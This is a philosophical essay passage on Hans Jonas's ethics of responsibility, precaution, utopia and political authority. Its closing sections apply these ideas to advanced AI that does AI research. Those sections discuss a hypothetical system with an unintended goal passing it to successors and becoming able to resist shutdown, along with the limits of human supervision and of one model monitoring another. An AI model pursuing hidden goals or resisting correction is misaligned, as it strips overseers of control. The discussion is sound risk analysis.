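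Jonas forbids B at any V, whereas the choice of someone who maximizes expected value depends on V. If he puts V at 50,000, B has an expected value of 49.9 and he will choose it. If he puts V at a million, B has an expected value of −900.1 and he will choose A.

His position looks less extreme if such choices keep recurring. A government that chose B a thousand times would have only about a 37 per cent chance (0.999^1000) of avoiding disaster. Even if we drop V and suppose that the disaster merely ends all further gains, a government that always chose B would collect 100 on average 999 times before the disaster, or 99,900 in total. One that always chose A would overtake this total after about ten thousand rounds. So a maximizer who expected humanity to face many such choices would agree with Jonas. The maximizer would disagree if the chance of disaster were one in a billion, since A would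 then need about ten billion rounds to catch up. Jonas would still forbid B, unless he dismissed so small a chance as a pessimist's fantasy.

Now suppose A is dangerous too, with a 0.998 probability of bringing its gain of 10 and a 0.002 probability of destroying humanity.

| Policy | Gain if all goes well | Chance of losing everything | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, when safe | 10 | 0 | 10 |
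| A, when dangerous | 10 | 0.002 | 9.98 − 0.002V |
| B | 100 | 0.001 | 99.9 − 0.001V |

B now offers a larger gain than A at half the risk, and its lead in expected value, 89.92 + 0.001V, grows with V, the value we place on humanity. But both policies put humanity at stake, so Jonas's rule forbids both, and if there is no third policy, the government cannot obey the rule. Calling the loss infinite makes things worse, because a thousandth of an infinite loss is as large as two thousandths of it.

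One repair, which keeps much of what Jonas wanted, is for the government to choose the policy with the lowest chance of losing everything and consider other gains only to break a tie. It would choose A in the original case and B in the changed one, without needing a figure for V. However, it would have to give up a cure for cancer to reduce the danger from 0.001 to 0.000999, which few people would accept. It would also need forecasters who can say which of two policies is more dangerous, if not by how much, but Jonas thought that forecasters of remote effects can often do little more than list possibilities.

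Nuclear deterrence is a real example of such a choice. Opponents of deterrence said that a state that keeps nuclear weapons may one day start a war that ends civilization. Its defenders said that a state that gives them up makes such a war more likely, because its enemies will take more risks. Both sides appealed to the same catastrophe, so Jonas's instruction to listen to the prophecy of doom could not settle the dispute.

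### Risks on every side

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein makes this point about precaution in general. *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) criticizes the **precautionary principle**, the rule that lack of scientific certainty is no reason to put off measures against serious harm. Sunstein accepts its mild forms and agrees that it can make sense to spend a lot to guard against a small chance of disaster. He objects to the strong form, which requires regulators to act against an activity even if nobody can show that it is likely to do significant harm. He argues that this principle leads "in no direction at all", because regulating and doing nothing both carry risks, so the principle, applied consistently, forbids both.

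Sunstein argues that people find the precautionary principle useful only because they overlook some of the risks, and he gives five psychological reasons. People mind losses more than they value equal gains. They wrongly believe that nature is benign. They worry more about dangers that come easily to mind, so air crashes concern them more than heat waves. They focus on how bad an outcome would be and neglect its probability. They also overlook the wider effects of regulation.

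Several of these descriptions fit Jonas rather well. He tells us to dwell on vivid pictures of disaster, which makes some dangers come to mind more easily than others. His remark that our evolutionary inheritance cannot be so bad is close to the belief in a benign nature. But he has an answer on loss aversion, which Sunstein treats as a bias. It is one when people refuse a fair exchange, but it is reasonable to be reluctant to gamble with something irreplaceable.

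Sunstein (2005), in *Laws of Fear*, adds that different cultures focus on very different risks, and that precautions create dangers of their own. This counts against Jonas's idea that evils are obvious to everyone. Jonas could reply that people across these cultures agree that mass death is bad and differ only about where the danger lies, but a government has to know this before it can act.

Jonas's rule is also narrower than the principle Sunstein attacks. Sunstein's cases include arsenic, pesticides and the regulation of medicines, where neither choice threatens humanity as a whole. Jonas allows ordinary weighing of costs and benefits in such cases, so his rule does not paralyze anyone. The charge of paralysis applies to Jonas only when both courses might end humanity or its capacity for responsibility. Such cases are fewer, but he designed the rule for them.

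In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), the American philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed a restricted precautionary principle. He based it on the political philosopher John Rawls's account of when it is reasonable to follow "maximin", the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Three conditions have to hold: the people deciding have no reliable probabilities, they care little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees, and the other options have outcomes they cannot accept. Gardiner added that they should consider only realistic threats.

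The example above does not meet Gardiner's conditions because the probabilities are known, so his principle would not forbid B. It would support Jonas's choice of A if nobody knew the probabilities and the extra 90 mattered little to people who already had 10. When A is dangerous too, no option guarantees an acceptable minimum, and the principle does not apply. It thus avoids contradictory commands, but it gives a government in that position no guidance. Gardiner's principle seems better than Jonas's because it justifies ignoring probabilities when none are worth using, while Jonas would have us set aside even reliable ones.

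Any such rule needs a threshold of plausibility, because a disaster is easy to invent. One person can say that a new particle accelerator might destroy the earth, and another that without it we will miss the discovery that would save us from a later threat. If mere possibility were enough, anyone could veto any project, and anyone else could veto the decision to abandon it. Jonas recognized this problem when he asked for threats that are serious and sufficiently founded, but he gave no test for them, and elsewhere in the chapter he says that mere possibilities of this order are unacceptable. The two statements conflict, and the first is the better one.

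A reasonable test would be whether scientists know of a mechanism that could cause the harm, and whether any observation supports it. The accumulation of carbon dioxide passes this test. The same test has to apply to the dangers of doing nothing, or the threshold will favour whichever side sets it. Jonas held that people make prophecies of doom to prevent what they foretell. Forecasters' past records are of limited help, because a successful warning and an unnecessary one both look like false alarms afterwards.

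Franzini Tibaldeo (2015) offers a different defence in *Heurystyka strachu* ("The Heuristics of Fear"). He treats fear as a guide to what matters to us, and he notes that the duty of responsibility rests on Jonas's theory of being, not on fear. If this is the whole doctrine, Sunstein's criticisms do not apply to it, because a person who learns from *Brave New World* that he values independence has not yet made any decision about risk.

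The text supports this reading of "heuristics", because Jonas introduces the word when discussing how we discover principles and only later turns to forecasts and wagers. But this reading does not remove the decision rule, since Jonas says that the principle about wagers binds us unconditionally and is not a counsel of prudence. In the preface to the English edition, which Dinneen quotes, he joins the two parts by arguing that the size of the stakes and the weakness of our predictions lead to "the pragmatic rule" of putting doom before bliss. So anyone who defends the heuristics of fear as a way of finding values still has to answer Sunstein's criticism of the rule.

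### Jonas and the precautionary principle in law

According to Dinneen, scholars generally accept that *The Imperative of Responsibility* laid the theoretical foundation for the precautionary principle, although Jonas never names it. The historian Hava Tirosh-Samuelson goes further, saying that Jonas formulated the principle. Bertrand (2019) replies in *The Roots of Hans Jonas' Ethics of the Future, and Precaution* that there are two kinds of precaution involved that need to be distinguished.

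The dates also count against the stronger statement. Sunstein traces the legal principle to the *Vorsorgeprinzip* ("principle of foresight"), on which German governments based their environmental policy in the mid-1970s, before Jonas's book appeared in 1979. His address had been in print since 1972, but in English and in American publications, and it contained neither the rule about forecasts nor the principle about wagers. In the United States, Congress had already arrived at the idea without Jonas in 1970, when it told regulators to set air quality standards with "an adequate margin of safety".

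Jonas could have influenced the principle's later history, since it spread through international law after his book became a best seller in Germany. The United Nations' World Charter for Nature (1982) says that where people do not fully understand the possible harm, "the activities should not proceed". This resembles Jonas's position, but the resemblance is weak evidence of influence because the principle already existed in German policy. He more likely gave environmentalists a philosophical justification for a practice that officials had begun without him.

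The legal principle and Jonas's rule also differ in content. The best-known legal wording is that of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at the United Nations conference on environment and development in 1992:

| | Rio Declaration | Jonas |
|---|---|---|
| Which dangers | Serious or irreversible damage to the environment | Loss of humanity's existence or essence |
| What uncertainty means | It is no excuse for postponing measures | We should treat a well-founded threat as if it were certain |
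| What role cost plays | Measures should be cost-effective, and states act according to their capabilities | No gain can justify the risk |

Under the Rio wording, a government may still decide that a measure costs too much. The Wingspread Declaration, which a meeting of environmentalists issued in 1998, is stricter and places the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity. In one respect it is also stricter than Jonas, since it applies to any threat to health or the environment. An official deciding about a pesticide that may be poisoning one river can use either declaration, while Jonas's rule applies only if the pesticide endangers humanity as a whole.

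## Utopia and political power

Jonas's rule forbids people to gamble with humanity, but he thought industrial societies do this without deciding to. A rule cannot stop such a process unless someone has the will and power to apply it. In the last two chapters of *The Imperative of Responsibility*, he asked who might have both, and why so many people did not want the process to stop.

### Outcomes nobody chose

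Thomas More could design a whole society in his *Utopia* (1516) because nobody was going to build it. Jonas valued such designs as mental games that might teach us something. In his 1972 address, he argued that modern technology has an "inherently 'utopian' drift" because it changes the condition of the whole earth and everyone on it, a scale of change once found only in invented utopias. Engineers plan some of these changes, but others are unplanned, such as the suburbs and warmer climate that resulted from a century of driving. Jonas called these unplanned changes "automatic utopianism".

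Theis lists the forces that Jonas thought drive technological development: competition, population growth, the vision of an ever better life, and rulers' wish for control. Inventions also spread quickly around the world, so a firm or state that holds back alone usually loses ground to others. Jonas concluded that everyday decisions, which once needed only common prudence, now need wisdom about ultimate ends. He thought that people lack this wisdom and that many no longer believe it exists, so he recommended restraint as the next best thing.

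The word "utopian" describes the scale of the process better than its origin, because a utopia is something people want, and drivers did not set out to warm the climate. But Jonas thought people tolerate the process because they believe it leads somewhere better. He found the fullest statement of this belief in Ernst Bloch's work.

### Bloch and the Baconian programme

Bloch (1885–1977) was a German Marxist who, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ernst Bloch*, was briefly East Germany's leading philosopher before the party's ideologists turned against him. In *The Principle of Hope* (1954–1959) he collected daydreams, fairy tales, buildings, music and religious visions, and found in all of them a longing for a life that people have "not yet" had. He held that the world is unfinished. He had little respect for abstract utopias, which he considered mere wishes, and wanted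 concrete ones built on real tendencies in the present, which he thought Marx had identified. Jonas chose the German title *Das Prinzip Verantwortung* as an answer to Bloch's *Das Prinzip Hoffnung*, an allusion lost in the English title. Jonas's book appeared in 1979, two years after Bloch's death.

Jonas regarded Marxism as an heir of Francis Bacon, who had promised that knowledge of nature would give people power over it. Jonas thought Bacon's programme had succeeded so well that people lost control of their own power and now need a further power to restrain it. The Marxists wanted to take over the programme and run it for everyone's benefit, which he thought would only speed it up.

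Nielsen-Sikora (2015), in *Ist das „Prinzip Verantwortung“ noch aktuell?*, thinks that the East-West conflict strongly influenced Jonas's criticism of Bloch. This is probably true of its tone, but Jonas's main arguments apply to anyone who expects machines to end scarcity, Marxist or not. At the ceremony for the Friedenspreis des Deutschen Buchhandels (1987), the philosopher Robert Spaemann praised Jonas for explaining the collapse of utopias that were three hundred years old, much older than communism. Spaemann dated its start to the first oil crisis.

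### How much the earth can bear

Bloch wrote that a few hundred pounds of uranium and thorium would be enough to make the Sahara disappear and turn Siberia and Greenland into a Riviera. Jonas replied that even raising everyone to the living standard of the rich countries would take too much energy. According to the Claremont Review of Books, he expected this to exhaust fossil fuels, and the waste heat from nuclear power to upset the climate. A much smaller population might live this way, but he feared the "monstrous measures" that fanatics would use to shrink it.

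Jonas was right that burning fossil fuels on that scale would be disastrous, but his argument about heat is weaker. If ten billion people each used 10 kilowatts, about as much as an American uses now, they would release 100 trillion watts of heat. The earth's surface is about 510 trillion square metres, so this comes to 0.2 watts per square metre, roughly a tenth of the warming effect of the carbon dioxide people have already added to the air. Waste heat becomes a serious problem only if growth continues. At 2 per cent a year, energy use rises tenfold in about 116 years, and its heat would then match the present warming effect of that carbon dioxide.

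Natural limits therefore rule out endless growth, but they do not clearly rule out a comfortable life for everyone. Solar power adds little heat, which further weakens Jonas's case against universal comfort. Mining, farmland and the loss of species may set tighter limits than energy does, but this has to be established case by case.

### Work as a hobby

Jonas's other objection would hold even if energy were unlimited. Bloch expected machines to take over all drudgery, until people's occupations and their hobbies became the same thing. Jonas thought this would ruin the hobby. A hobby loses its spontaneity when it becomes a duty, and its freedom when the state supervises it, as he thought the state would have to. Worst of all, it loses its connection with reality, because "what they are doing does not really matter". A man who fishes when machines supply all the fish can stop, or do it badly,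 and nobody will go hungry. Jonas thought that people who knew this about everything they did would lose their dignity.

This is a good argument against inventing tasks to keep people busy. But activities can matter without being necessary for survival, as when the other players in a quartet depend on a violinist to come in on time. Jonas's own theory provides a better example, since he considered the care of a child the model of all responsibility, and a child would still need someone's care in a world without drudgery. Bloch's utopia would be as empty as Jonas feared only if people also left their care for one another to machines.

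### Whether true humanity lies ahead

Marx called all history up to his own time the prehistory of human society, and Bloch likewise expected the true human being to appear at the end of history. Jonas answered that the true human being has always existed. People have been capable of both greatness and wretchedness throughout history, and their "ambiguity is inseparable from" their humanity. A creature that could only be good would not be human. Believing that the true human being is still to come is also dangerous, because anyone who thinks of living people as a preliminary stage will find it easier to sacrifice them.

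Chernilo argues in *Responsibility* that Jonas, like the revolutionaries he criticizes, puts the future above the present, and that he leaves unclear how much living people may have to give up. The poor of today may need to use resources that later generations will miss. The criticism is fair with regard to the poor. But Jonas asks the living to leave later people the same possibilities they have, and unlike the revolutionaries, he does not think later people will be worth more than the living.

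Jonas is also closer to Bloch than his polemic suggests. He wanted to "keep open the horizon of possibilities" that exists as long as there are human beings, an aim Bloch could have endorsed. But Bloch expected this openness to lead to a final home, while Jonas thought no later state would ever settle what a human being is.

### Hope and injustice

Bloch's best argument concerns people who have little to preserve. A mill worker who believes there have always been rich and poor has no reason to join a strike. She first has to imagine a life she has never seen, and hope makes her imagine it. Fear of losing what exists comes more naturally to those who are doing well. The philosopher Arno Münster, who defends Bloch against Jonas, complains that liberals and conservatives join in rejecting utopias as naive or totalitarian. He grants that some, such as Tommaso Campanella's *City of the Sun*, contain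 the seeds of a totalitarian order, but denies that this is true of utopian thinking as such.

Bloch also did not think that success was certain. In a 1964 radio debate with the philosopher Theodor Adorno, he discussed Bertolt Brecht's line "something's missing" and distinguished hope from confidence, because hope can be disappointed. Adorno said that we cannot paint a picture of the right state of things but know quite precisely what is wrong. This is close to Jonas's heuristics of fear, although Adorno was defending utopia.

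Jonas's answer was to "unhook the demands of justice, charity, and reason from the bait of utopia". Hunger is a reason to feed people, whether or not a new kind of human being will follow. The history of reform mostly supports him. Opponents of slavery had to believe that a society could do without slaves, but not that it would be perfect. They did need hope, while defenders of slavery relied on fear, predicting ruin and bloodshed if the slaves went free. Jonas's rule about forecasts would not have supported the defenders' argument, because it covers only threats to humanity as a whole. But a reader who takes "fear first" as a general attitude to politics would often end up on the wrong side of such disputes.

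Jonas granted that nobody can act without some hope of achieving something. He defended his emphasis on fear with Aristotle's advice, which Dinneen quotes, to lean away from the fault one is more likely to commit. He thought his contemporaries were much more likely to hope too much. That was a judgement about rich countries in the 1970s, and it may not hold for a poor country or a discouraged generation.

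### Who speaks for people not yet born

Jonas already doubted in 1972 that representative government could restrain technology. Elected officials answer to people who can vote, complain or sue, and those who will suffer most from today's decisions can do none of this. "The non-existent has no lobby," he said, "and the unborn are powerless." By the time they can complain, those responsible will be dead. He asked what force could represent the future in the present, but put the question aside until he had a theory of what that force should demand.

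Seven years later Jonas returned to the subject, on the assumption that humanity was heading for a general catastrophe. People in rich countries would have to consume less, and he doubted they would do so voluntarily. One section of the book asks whether Marxism or capitalism was better fitted to counter the danger. In theory Marxism had several advantages. Planners can produce for people's needs instead of for profit, rulers can impose unpopular measures, and the movement had taught its followers to make sacrifices for a common cause. The German philosopher Hermann Lübbe recalls that Jonas thought socialism ought, by its own principles, to steer civilization better than liberal systems do, because it identifies the interests of individuals with those of the collective.

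Jonas did not find this advantage in practice. He saw communist states pursue economic gain collectively, as firms did privately, and worship technology at least as much. The ecological record supports his view. From the 1960s Soviet planners diverted the rivers that fed the Aral Sea to irrigate cotton, and by 1990 the sea had lost more than half its water. The planners had the authority to stop but continued in order to meet the plan's cotton targets.

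### Tyranny and the noble lie

Even so, Jonas still considered an authoritarian solution. If things became bad enough, he wrote, the best hope might be a "well-intentioned, well-informed tyranny possessed of the right insights", and a Marxism without its utopian dreams might provide the framework. The public would also have to accept austerity. In Plato's *Republic*, the rulers tell the citizens a "noble lie", that the god mixed different metals into their souls, to make them accept their places in the city. Jonas considered a modern version in which rulers act from fear of disaster but let the people believe that they are building a better world. He called mass deception a dangerous game, and said that a "new Machiavelli" would have to teach it in secret. If people could not bear the truth, "the good lie must do service". But he also wondered whether this underestimated them, because "the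 grim truth can also inspire", and he called that the better hope.

Kerry Whiteside, an American political theorist, concludes that Jonas's reasoning leads to eco-authoritarianism, the view that only undemocratic rule can protect the environment. He also accuses Jonas of comparing real democracies with an ideal communist state. Chernilo finds it hard to reconcile these passages with Jonas's experience of losing his civil rights in 1933. He adds that if we should preserve self-legislation for later generations, Jonas should not judge democratic decisions so harshly.

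Dinneen defends Jonas on both points. He notes that Jonas also examined actual communist regimes, and he reads the passages on tyranny as a use of the heuristics of fear. In his view, Jonas describes the tyranny that an ecological collapse would make necessary so that people will choose restraint while they still can, much as Huxley's readers recoil from his contented state. Dinneen cites Jonas's remark that the solution should come "freely if possible, compelled if necessary". This reading is also plausible because nobody who seriously planned a secret doctrine would publish it in a book for the general public.

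Jonas's passages on tyranny are a warning, but also a sincere statement of what he would accept as a last resort. He lists tyranny's advantages, which he would hardly do if he only wanted to frighten his readers. In a lecture from the 1980s, which he reprinted in *Philosophische Untersuchungen und metaphysische Vermutungen*, he wrote that people might have to accept a pause in freedom if their physical survival required it. He trusted that freedom would return, since the capacity for it lasts as long as human beings do, but he also said that we must act now so that such a pause never becomes necessary.

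The last resort is hard to reconcile with his own principles. He held that the existence of humanity takes priority over its quality, which favours a temporary tyranny over extinction. But he also forbade anyone to risk the human essence, and people who give up their freedom cannot be sure of getting it back. His rule about forecasts means we should also consider the worst case here, a tyranny that lasts and leaves people unable to take responsibility for anything. Once people discover the noble lie, they will not believe the next true warning, and a policy that has to last for centuries cannot rely on the lie staying secret.

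### Commissioners and courts

Several countries have since tried to give the future a voice without giving anyone the power of a tyrant:

| Institution | Power | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Israel, parliamentary commissioner (2001–2006) | Could examine bills, demand information and ask for time to give an opinion | Parliament appointed no successor |
| Hungary, ombudsman for future generations (from 2008) | Could investigate complaints and challenge harmful projects | Since 2012 only a deputy to the general ombudsman |
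| Wales, Future Generations Commissioner (since 2016) | Advises public bodies and reviews their decisions, but cannot overrule them | Still exists |
| Philippines, Supreme Court (1993) | Let children sue over logging on behalf of generations unborn | The plaintiffs did not pursue the case in the lower court |
| Germany, Federal Constitutional Court (2021) | Struck down part of the 2019 climate law | Parliament set stricter targets within months |

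The best-known Welsh case concerned a motorway around Newport that would have cost well over a billion pounds and crossed protected wetlands. The commissioner, Sophie Howe, argued that the plan did not properly consider future generations. In 2019 the First Minister cancelled it, although a public inquiry had recommended it. He said he would have refused it on environmental grounds even if the money had been available. Howe probably helped change the debate, but he made the decision and could have ignored her.

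The German judges had much more power. The climate law set targets only up to 2030, and they found that it left so many of the necessary cuts for later that making them might drastically restrict people's freedom. Parliament then raised the target for 2030 from 55 to 65 per cent below the 1990 level and brought climate neutrality forward from 2050 to 2045. But the judges protected young people already alive, and said that the unborn have no fundamental rights of their own. This agrees with Jonas's view that only what exists can make a claim, but it also means that the judges' reasoning covers decades rather than centuries.

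These cases suggest that advocates for future generations achieve little unless someone has to obey them, and that parliaments tend to weaken those who become a nuisance. A court is harder to abolish, and it suits Jonas's imperative rather well, since he set a condition that every policy must meet and judges are used to enforcing conditions. But courts can do this only if voters have already accepted constitutional limits on their own power, as in Germany, which added the state's responsibility toward future generations to its constitution in 1994.

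### Whether restraint needs more authority

Jonas and his critics disagree about whether restraint on this scale needs an authority that democracies lack. Democracies can compel people. Britain rationed food from 1940 to 1954, and its voters changed the government twice in those years. But everyone could see the shortage, whereas Jonas was concerned with dangers that grow slowly and mostly affect other people. In such cases democracies lack the motive to impose restraint, and being a tyrant does not give a ruler that motive either. Jonas assumes his tyrant has it when he calls the tyranny well-intentioned and well-informed.

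China's one-child policy comes close to Jonas's model. In 1980 its rulers severely restricted births for the sake of the country's future, partly on the advice of scientists. Yet the birth rate had already fallen by about half in the 1970s under milder measures, and the government kept the policy until 2015, long after its own demographers had warned of an ageing population. Rulers who can impose restraint without consent can also persist in a mistake. Since Jonas thought nobody can predict the remote effects of large interventions, he had a strong reason to prefer governments that others can correct.

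A single country's tyranny would not solve the problem, because all countries share the atmosphere. Either states agree on limits, as dictatorships and democracies did to protect the ozone layer, or one authority imposes them on the whole world. Jonas allowed a statesman to risk his nation in an emergency partly because other peoples would survive if he failed. A world tyranny would leave no one outside it, so by Jonas's own principle no one may take the risk of creating one.

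## What the ethic implies for advanced AI

Jonas wrote little about computers. His critique of cybernetics concerns machines that steer themselves. *Seventeenth Century and After*, an essay he reprinted in *Philosophical Essays* (1974), discusses computers only at the end of a short history of technology.

Early steam engines gave people a new way to make the goods they already made, above all cloth. Chemists later made substances that nature does not produce, and electrical engineers worked with a force that nobody had handled before physicists described it. Jonas thought that technology then began to create goals as well as serve them, because inventors offered people things they had not yet thought of wanting. His extreme case was electronics. People have always needed food and shelter, but only an industrial civilization needs so much information and control. He wrote that computers would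 have been "condemned to idleness" a hundred years earlier, yet his own world could no longer do without them. He concluded that "technology is stronger than politics".

Jonas was probably wrong about the idle computers. Charles Babbage designed an engine to calculate mathematical tables in the 1820s, and the astronomers, navigators and insurers who relied on such tables would have used a computer at once. Jonas's general point is stronger than his example, since AI developers often find out what a system can do only after training it, and then look for uses. But they also promise to satisfy very old wishes, such as freedom from disease, so the same technology can serve old goals and create new ones.

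Anything people say about Jonas and present-day AI is an inference from his ethics. Some papers only cite him, such as *Deciding how to respond* (2025), which presents a framework for officials who have to react to AI systems. Ngono (2024) instead starts from Jonas's metaphysics and theology, and concludes that it makes no sense to speak of an AI system's responsibility and that the success of AI therefore increases the responsibility of human beings.

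*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion through international law. Some legal scholars have asked whether people should be less responsible for harm that an AI system does, since nobody can foresee all its abilities at the design stage. The paper argues that developers should bear more responsibility if they know they cannot predict a system's effects and build it anyway despite a grave risk. Jonas, who made admitting ignorance a part of ethics, would surely have agreed. The principle is sound, but it mainly settles who is to blame after the harm is done, and the disasters that worried Jonas most might leave nobody to assign blame.

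### When AI systems do the AI research

Jonas argued that modern technology should be treated differently from older crafts because its effects are vast, cumulative, and often irreversible, because human power grows faster than foresight, and because humanity as a whole may be at stake. These reasons can be used to test one decision that AI companies now face.

AI researchers propose changes to how they train a model, test them in experiments, and build the successful ones into the next model. AI systems can increasingly do this work themselves. Anthropic (September 2026), the American developer of the Claude models, estimated in a post on measuring the pace of AI development that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. A company might go further and let its systems choose most of the questions,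 run most of the experiments and judge most of the results.

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which applies whether the company observes the acceleration or only expects it. In its share-sale filing, as amended on 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold because of "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not because of anything it had observed in current models. Five days earlier, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, had estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought that help from AI probably explained most of the difference.

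Jonas would have approved of acting on an expectation, because he made it a duty to imagine a technology's effects before anyone has experienced them. A company that waits to observe a runaway acceleration may be too late to slow it. Still, companies list dangers in such filings partly to protect themselves from investor lawsuits. While the announcement is good evidence of what Anthropic expects, it is weak evidence that the expectation changed what the company does.

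| Jonas's test | AI systems that do most AI research |
|---|---|
| Scale | A few companies make the decision, and its effects reach everyone |
| Accumulation | Each system helps to build the next, so a hidden flaw can pass down the line |
| Irreversibility | Developers can delete a system, but cannot recall a method that others have learned |
| Foresight and power | Systems may improve faster than people can learn to evaluate them |
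| Humanity at stake | Possible, if systems pursue unintended goals and become able to resist correction |

Advanced AI meets Jonas's test of accumulation more fully than his own examples do. The effects of driving built up over a century and helped change the climate, but AI's effects can also build up because it can help design better AI.

It is less clear whether people could reverse the decision. At first, a company can easily stop an experiment, go back to an earlier model or put its researchers in charge again. This becomes harder as staff lose practice, investors come to count on the faster pace, and rivals adopt the same methods. Jonas's remark that people take the first step freely and the second as slaves describes this well.

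The evidence on foresight comes from METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026). A model's "time horizon" is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours, and the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace it would grow about tenfold in a year (2^(12/3.6) ≈ 10), to about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. Someone who spent an afternoon checking that much work would have to take most of it on trust.

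Jonas wanted forecasters who know more than the engineers whose work they judge. METR's access to Anthropic's internal data was a step in that direction. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. That may be a good reason, but it means the public has to trust the forecasters.

Jonas's wager rule forbids staking humanity's existence or essence for any gain, so the most important question is whether advanced AI puts either at stake. One known way it could is if a system that has learned an unintended goal designs and tests its successors. It may pass the goal on to them, and people may discover this only when they can no longer shut the systems down. Researchers have already seen systems pursue a task in ways nobody wanted, but they have not seen people lose the ability to shut systems down. The threat is therefore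 much better founded than the fantasies Jonas excluded, but less well founded than climate warming.

### Stopping altogether

Jonas's argument against a great gamble depends on three claims: that the gamble puts humanity at stake, that no gain can justify this, and that declining the gamble avoids the danger. Four positions in the present debate about AI differ in which of these claims they include.

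| Position | Does AI-run research put humanity at stake? | Could a gain justify that? | Would stopping avoid the danger? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Yes | No | Yes, if every state stops |
| Supervised steps | Not while people can check and undo each step | No | Only for a time, and people would learn less |
| Danger on both sides | Yes, and so does refusing AI | Sometimes, since every choice carries the risk | No |
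| Present harms first | Nobody has shown it | No, but few decisions are of this kind | Most present harms would remain |

In *Entre a destruição e a redenção*, Henriques (2025) uses Jonas to defend Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American theorist of AI safety. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Yudkowsky did not sign because he thought six months was far too short. He expected that if anyone built an AI much more intelligent than humans under present conditions, everyone on earth would die. It had taken more than sixty years to get from the idea of AI to the systems of 2023, and he thought making a superhuman system safe could take at least half as long. Researchers usually learn from failed attempts, but in his view they could not learn from a failure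 with superhuman AI because nobody would survive it.

Yudkowsky therefore asked for an indefinite worldwide moratorium. Governments would shut down the large chip clusters that companies use to train models, limit the computing power anyone may use for training, and track every such chip sold. If a state refused, others would have to be willing to destroy its data centres with airstrikes.

Henriques also compares the consequences of being wrong about AI. If the critics are right and nobody stops its development, we and our children die. If the enthusiasts are right and governments stop it anyway, the world loses some time and some competition for profit. He sees the concern for the next generation on which Jonas built his ethics in Yudkowsky's writing about his own daughter.

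This argument is strong as long as stopping leads to nothing worse than delay. But an air strike on a data centre in a country with nuclear weapons could start a nuclear war, and then enforcing the ban would itself put humanity at stake. Henriques also asks for too little evidence when he writes that a merely possible danger is reason enough to pause, since anyone could veto anything on that basis. A 2022 survey offers him better evidence. The median expert saw a 10 per cent chance that people would fail to control advanced AI and that this would lead to extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. These are guesses about something that has never happened, and the question combined two outcomes. Even so, a danger that experts put anywhere near 10 per cent is more than merely possible.

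Jonas (1979) discussed such emergencies in *Hen imod en teknologietik*, the Danish translation of the end of his essay "Toward a Philosophy of Technology". He compared a humanity whose planet might become uninhabitable to people in a lifeboat. In that situation, he wrote, averting the catastrophe comes before everything else, including every pursuit of the good, and suspends otherwise inviolable prohibitions. A defender of air strikes could cite this passage, but Jonas concluded that we must never let humanity get into the lifeboat, because people who are trying only to survive have no room left for ethics. That is a reason to prefer early limits that states can agree on peacefully over late ones that somebody has to impose by force.

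The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (October 2025) called for such a limit. It would prohibit developing AI that surpasses people at essentially all mental tasks until scientists broadly agree that this can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the U.S. Congress. The bill, which has not become law, would outlaw superintelligent systems and those with listed "precursor" traits, and would pause the development of advanced AI. *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (Reason, November 2026) objects that the bill would cover systems people already use.

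Jonas would not have found that objection decisive, since he wanted people to be most watchful at the beginning. But a ban on harmless systems gives up benefits without making humanity safer. Casar has since prioritized a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI. Of these measures, this ban best fits the wager rule, because it would prohibit the process that may escape supervision while still letting people use the systems they have. An American ban, however, would bind only developers in the United States.

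### Small steps under supervision

Someone can fully accept the wager rule and still want development to continue. People learn to control powerful systems by building weaker ones, testing them and correcting what goes wrong. A ban would stop much of this learning, and whoever resumed the work would know little more than the people who had stopped. Jonas praised evolution for proceeding by small changes that never put the whole at risk. If AI development proceeds in the same way, the argument goes, no single supervised step puts humanity at stake, so the rule does not forbid any of them.

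The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, is close to this position. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) reports that the act would place government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that affect third parties, and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Evaluators inside a company could see what METR's readers cannot. Liability would give developers a reason to look for problems, but only for accidents that leave someone alive to sue.

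Most of the draft's measures would start only after 18 months. If the time horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would grow 32-fold in that period, from 27 hours to more than twenty working weeks. The evaluators would then be supervising systems very different from those the legislators had in mind. The same problem arises on a smaller scale with every test. If evaluators need four months to judge a system and the company finishes its successor in two, they will always finish after the system has been replaced. Small steps therefore protect people only if someone can delay the next step until they understand the last one.

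In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a coordinated slowdown and a temporary moratorium on training the next generation of models. Zehnder (2026), in *#Verantwortungslücke 6*, a Swiss weekly commentary, reports that a series of safety problems prompted the call, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk publicly supported it, although the three men do not get on. But the call did not commit any company to slowing down alone, and about two months later Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for accelerated progress.

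Critics see a contradiction here. Signers of a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first (*Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, The Next Web, November 2026). But a company can sincerely want everyone to stop and still refuse to stop first. Jonas thought that competition drives technology in this way, so the sincere people involved do not change its course.

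The case for small steps is convincing while researchers understand the work and can stop it. It is much weaker when AI systems do most of the research, because the supervisors then depend on AI systems to find out what was done. Using one system to check another helps if the two fail in different ways, but systems built from the same model may well share a flaw.

### Danger on both sides

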